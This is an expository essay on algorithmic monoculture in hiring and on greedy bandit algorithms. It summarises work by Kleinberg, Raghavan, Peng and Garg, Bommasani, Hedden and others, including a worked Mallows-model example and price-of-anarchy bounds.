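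Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm always does about as well as the better of these two outcomes, because the bridges differ too little for the data to show reliably which is faster. Their theorem is about how losses grow with the number of drivers, and in this example the losses are tiny. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and only about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so the expected total loss is at most about 2.5.

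The harm nearly disappears when users are varied enough. This holds if the characteristics of each option differ slightly and randomly from one user to the next, and the same formula links characteristics to outcomes for everyone. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that looks best so far, then collects informative data without deliberate exploration. Its average losses are provably almost as low as those of any other algorithm. Its losses for the minority are also close to the lowest that any algorithm achieves, with or without the majority's data. No user has to accept an option that looks worse for the benefit of later users, which matters in medicine, where such experiments may be unethical or illegal.

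These guarantees weaken as the variation shrinks, and the bridge example has no variation because all drivers who start at the same point have the same options. The guarantees also depend on the options sharing one formula. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018), which introduced this way of modeling variation, shows that if each option has its own formula, the greedy algorithm needs some initial data on every option. An algorithm that matches the best alternative may still serve users poorly, because some problems remain hard for every algorithm even when users vary, as Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) prove in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*.

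## When many employers use the same algorithm

Each model so far has a single decision-maker. In chapter 6, Kleinberg and Raghavan add a second employer that competes for the same applicants and can use the same software. They show that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than human judgment. Earlier warnings about algorithmic monoculture drew on farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. That analogy implies that a more accurate shared algorithm helps in normal conditions and does damage only when something unexpected happens.

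### Two firms and one algorithm

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm chooses whether to rank candidates using its own human evaluator or the algorithm. The two human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same errors. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

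The theorem requires two conditions:

- Preference for the first position: when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of a ranking is better on average than the person it puts second.
- Preference for weaker competition: the firm that hires second does better on average if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

The first condition means that a committee with two posts to fill should hire its top choice, meet again the next day, and make a new list for the second post.

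If both conditions hold, then however accurate the humans are, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off when both use it than if both used humans. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

To see why, start with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the humans. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. If the algorithm were almost perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so two firms sharing the algorithm each do as well as a firm that uses a human while its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival also uses a human, so at this accuracy both firms would do better with their own human evaluators than with the shared algorithm. If the algorithm is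 slightly more accurate than this, a firm whose rival uses it prefers to use it too, but most of the gap remains, so both firms would still do better with humans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox. Each driver saves time by taking a new road, but when everyone takes it, the congestion makes all their trips longer than they were before the road opened.

### A worked example

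The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. It makes the probability of a ranking proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, the humans have φ = 2, and the algorithm has φ = 2.2. A human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives a firm's expected payoff. These figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

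| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the algorithm. So both firms adopt it and get 1.239 each, less than the 1.241 they would each have had with humans.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. With two human evaluators, the first hire is worth 1.429 on average and the second 1.054. With the shared algorithm, the first is worth 1.478 and the second exactly 1. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, but the second firm probably would if it used its own evaluator.

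The total is highest, at 2.509, when only one firm adopts the algorithm, but then the other firm gains by adopting it too. With these candidates and evaluators, the paradox occurs only in a narrow range of accuracy, when the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range the firms do not both adopt the algorithm, and above it they both gain. Within the range, the total loss is at most about 0.8%.

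Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. With three candidates and Gaussian errors (errors that follow a bell curve), the total can be about 4% lower. With three firms and four candidates in the Mallows model, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, monoculture has no effect, because once the first choice is gone, the next name on a shared list is as good on average as the first name on a new one. Under some error distributions, a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The paper therefore shows that the harm is possible in several standard models, but gives little evidence of how common it is. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that firms might not notice such losses, since no crisis would draw attention to them.

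### A market with many firms

The advantage of independent judgment can be much larger when there are many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill and applicants choose among their offers. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level that fills all the jobs. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same score for an applicant, equal to the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under polyculture, each firm's score has its own error, so an applicant gets a job if the highest of their many scores is above the cutoff.

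An applicant's highest score is a good guide to how they rank. If errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a single score is typically off by about 0.29. With 25 firms, an applicant's highest score is about 0.46 above the true value, typically varying by only 0.04. Everyone gets nearly the same boost, so the order of the applicants is nearly right. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms in a polyculture end up hiring only the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm is on its own. Under monoculture, adding firms does not change the number of mistakes.

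This requires very large errors to be rare, as they are with a Gaussian distribution. If they are common enough, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck. Peng and Garg later showed that polyculture approaches random selection in that case.

Applicants' interests differ from those of the firms. Under monoculture, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice, while under polyculture more people settle for a firm they like less. But a strong applicant who would almost certainly find some job under polyculture can end up with none under monoculture because of one bad score.

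### Whether monoculture shuts people out

That applicant is the critics' main concern. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of how often every decision-maker fails the same person, relative to how often this would happen if their failures were independent. If two firms each reject half of the same applicants, 25% would be rejected by both if the firms decided independently, and 50% if they shared an algorithm, which gives a ratio of 2. In experiments on three data sets, models trained on the same data failed the same people more often. Models adapted from one large general-purpose model did so only sometimes, depending on how they were adapted.

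*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined real hiring data, using about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, one of the vendors in the 2019 study, screened for 156 employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Some of these repeated rejections came from the same model, because 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, they found that each person would have been recommended for at least one position. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

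However, rejections can overlap more than chance would predict even when evaluators share nothing, because accurate evaluators tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large US firms, in which rejections looked independent. But those applications were fictitious and had randomized contents, so they cannot show how often employers agree about real people. The pymetrics data are also limited, because they include recommendations but not who got a job.

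Brian Hedden, a philosopher at MIT, and Raghavan judge hiring by who gets a job. Their reply starts from Peng and Garg's point that if 90 firms have one vacancy each and 100 people apply, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even with a shared algorithm, an applicant rejected by one firm may be hired by the next, because the first firm's favorite is no longer available. Polyculture seems to offer more chances only if one imagines that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which assumes that polyculture creates more jobs.

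A critic could object that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group, since one algorithm may be biased against it but 90 algorithms probably won't all be. Hedden and Raghavan respond that people can miss out under polyculture without any algorithm ranking them low. Someone who comes second on every list gets no job if each firm has a different favorite. If nothing is known about the algorithms, a given group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, and polyculture is worse if none does. In the pymetrics data, selection rates for all positions together satisfied the four-fifths rule, but 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This is evidence of bias in some models, but it is far from the extreme case of a group being ranked at the very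 bottom.

Critics also worry that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience, and that polyculture can also shut out the same people repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is jobless both years.

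Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether fairness depends on people's chances of getting a job. By their account, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people excluded by a shared screening algorithm could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She suggests adding some randomness to screening. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a chance to have a human read one's application is worth much if it doesn't change who gets the job. Giving each candidate some chance of the job doesn't guarantee fairness either. If one person deserves a 90% chance and another deserves a 10% chance, giving the job to the first person comes closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin.

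The argument from a fixed number of jobs is strong when firms keep looking until they fill their posts, but they may not. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of people. Suppose there are two firms, each able to interview 20% of the applicants, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and give the probability of passing both firms' interviews. If both firms interview the top 20%, they hire 18% of all applicants between them. If they divide the top 40%, they hire 32%. Firms that knew whom their rivals were interviewing would spread out without central direction. But Baek and colleagues find that a firm can't easily learn this from its own records, so the hiring platform would have to tell it. Without that information, monoculture could well leave more people jobless.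 Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this exception in a footnote.

### Gaming, pooled information and exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find the arguments about effort and gaming mixed. In the model from chapter 5, gaming works best against a single measure, which is a reason to avoid monoculture. But with many algorithms, an applicant may prefer to game one firm's test thoroughly. Polyculture also rewards people for sending more applications, and those able to send more are often better off already.

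Another worry is that a shared platform could score people once and pass the result to every employer, leaving them no chance to improve between applications. Hedden and Raghavan call this a caricature of monoculture, but it is closer to existing practice than the word "caricature" suggests. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for any application within 330 days.

They give more weight to the argument that independent evaluators bring more information, as in the 2021 and 2023 models. But both models assume that evaluators' errors are independent, and real evaluators share many biases. Managers tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A shared algorithm could also combine all the separate estimates in an ensemble.

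Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture all firms used one estimate, in polyculture each firm had its own, and in the ensemble all firms used the average of those separate estimates. Firms hired the best people with the ensemble, did almost as well in polyculture, and did worse in ordinary monoculture. The ranking was the same whether firms hired in turn or competed for candidates at the same time.

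The ensemble does better because averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1, which benefits every firm. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that producing 25 estimates is practical, since consulting every firm's hiring manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a vendor may not find it worthwhile to do both. Employers may therefore never be able to buy the kind of monoculture that the simulations support.

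Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is about exploration, the subject of chapter 3. If everyone follows one greedy algorithm, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon a good option permanently. Several separate systems would all have to make the same mistake for that option to be lost. If each has a 20% chance of settling on the worse of two options, three independent systems all do so only 0.8% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to fail to identify the better option. Their measure favors polyculture, though, because it is based on what an observer with everyone's data could work out, and under polyculture no user has all that data.

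Hiring forces some exploration because two firms can't employ the same person. Polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. An ensemble again made the best hires and generated about as much information as polyculture. In practice, large platforms also experiment deliberately, and variation among users helps, as in chapter 3.

### How bad the outcome can get

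In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how much firms could lose by each choosing its own ranking. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible social welfare divided by the lowest social welfare at an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing only its own choice. In the worked example, the price of anarchy is 2.509/2.478, or about 1.01.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, generalize the 2021 model to any number of firms and rankings and prove that the price of anarchy is never more than 2. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon.) They compare the people hired in the best outcome with those hired at equilibrium. If at least half the value of the best outcome comes from people whom some firm also hires at equilibrium, then the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best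 outcome. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who would still be available when a firm's turn came. In that case, if each firm considered switching alone to the ranking it uses in the best outcome, the values they could expect would add up to at least that much. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' total value at equilibrium must already be at least that high.

The proof requires rankings that are at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the other candidates rank. The Mallows model and Gaussian errors both meet this condition. Without it, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

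The bound also requires candidates' values to be non-negative, but Kleinberg and Raghavan allow a worker to cost more than they produce. Suppose the firms in the worked example pay each hire a wage of 1.24. Their choices stay the same, because they always hire someone, but the average profit is 0.0015 with two humans and −0.0012 with the shared algorithm. The ratio of a profit to a loss is not a useful measure of how large the difference is.

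Baek and colleagues also report a price of anarchy, which approaches 1 when there are many firms or when firms can interview very few people. They measure welfare by the number of hires, so it can't be negative. But all the firms in their model share an algorithm, so the result describes how well firms can adapt to monoculture and doesn't compare monoculture with polyculture.

Hedden and Raghavan cite the bound of 2 to argue that monoculture does only modest harm when firms are free to seek other information. This claim goes somewhat further than the proof. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues say the question remains open for Peng and Garg's model, where polyculture has its largest advantage. A factor of 2 also allows half the total value to be lost. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case that comes close to that loss, with two excellent candidates and many worthless ones. Every firm uses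 a ranking that reliably identifies only one of the two excellent candidates, and the other almost always goes unhired.

### What Raghavan has changed since 2021

Raghavan and Hedden restate the theorem and still accept that independent evaluators can collectively do better than a more accurate shared algorithm. They now stress that the gap in the 2021 model is modest and appears only under particular conditions. The earlier paper concluded that decision-makers who rely on identical or highly correlated evaluations "miss out on hidden gems." The ensemble is an exception, at least in principle, because all firms share one evaluation and still find more of the best candidates.

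Raghavan's view of exclusion has shifted more. The 2021 paper was about the average quality of hires and never argued that monoculture excludes more people. Hedden and Raghavan point out that it only described exclusion as a common concern and did not explicitly endorse the argument. But the same passage called exclusion "clearly also a significant concern," and Raghavan is now unconvinced by any version of the objection that he and Hedden examined.
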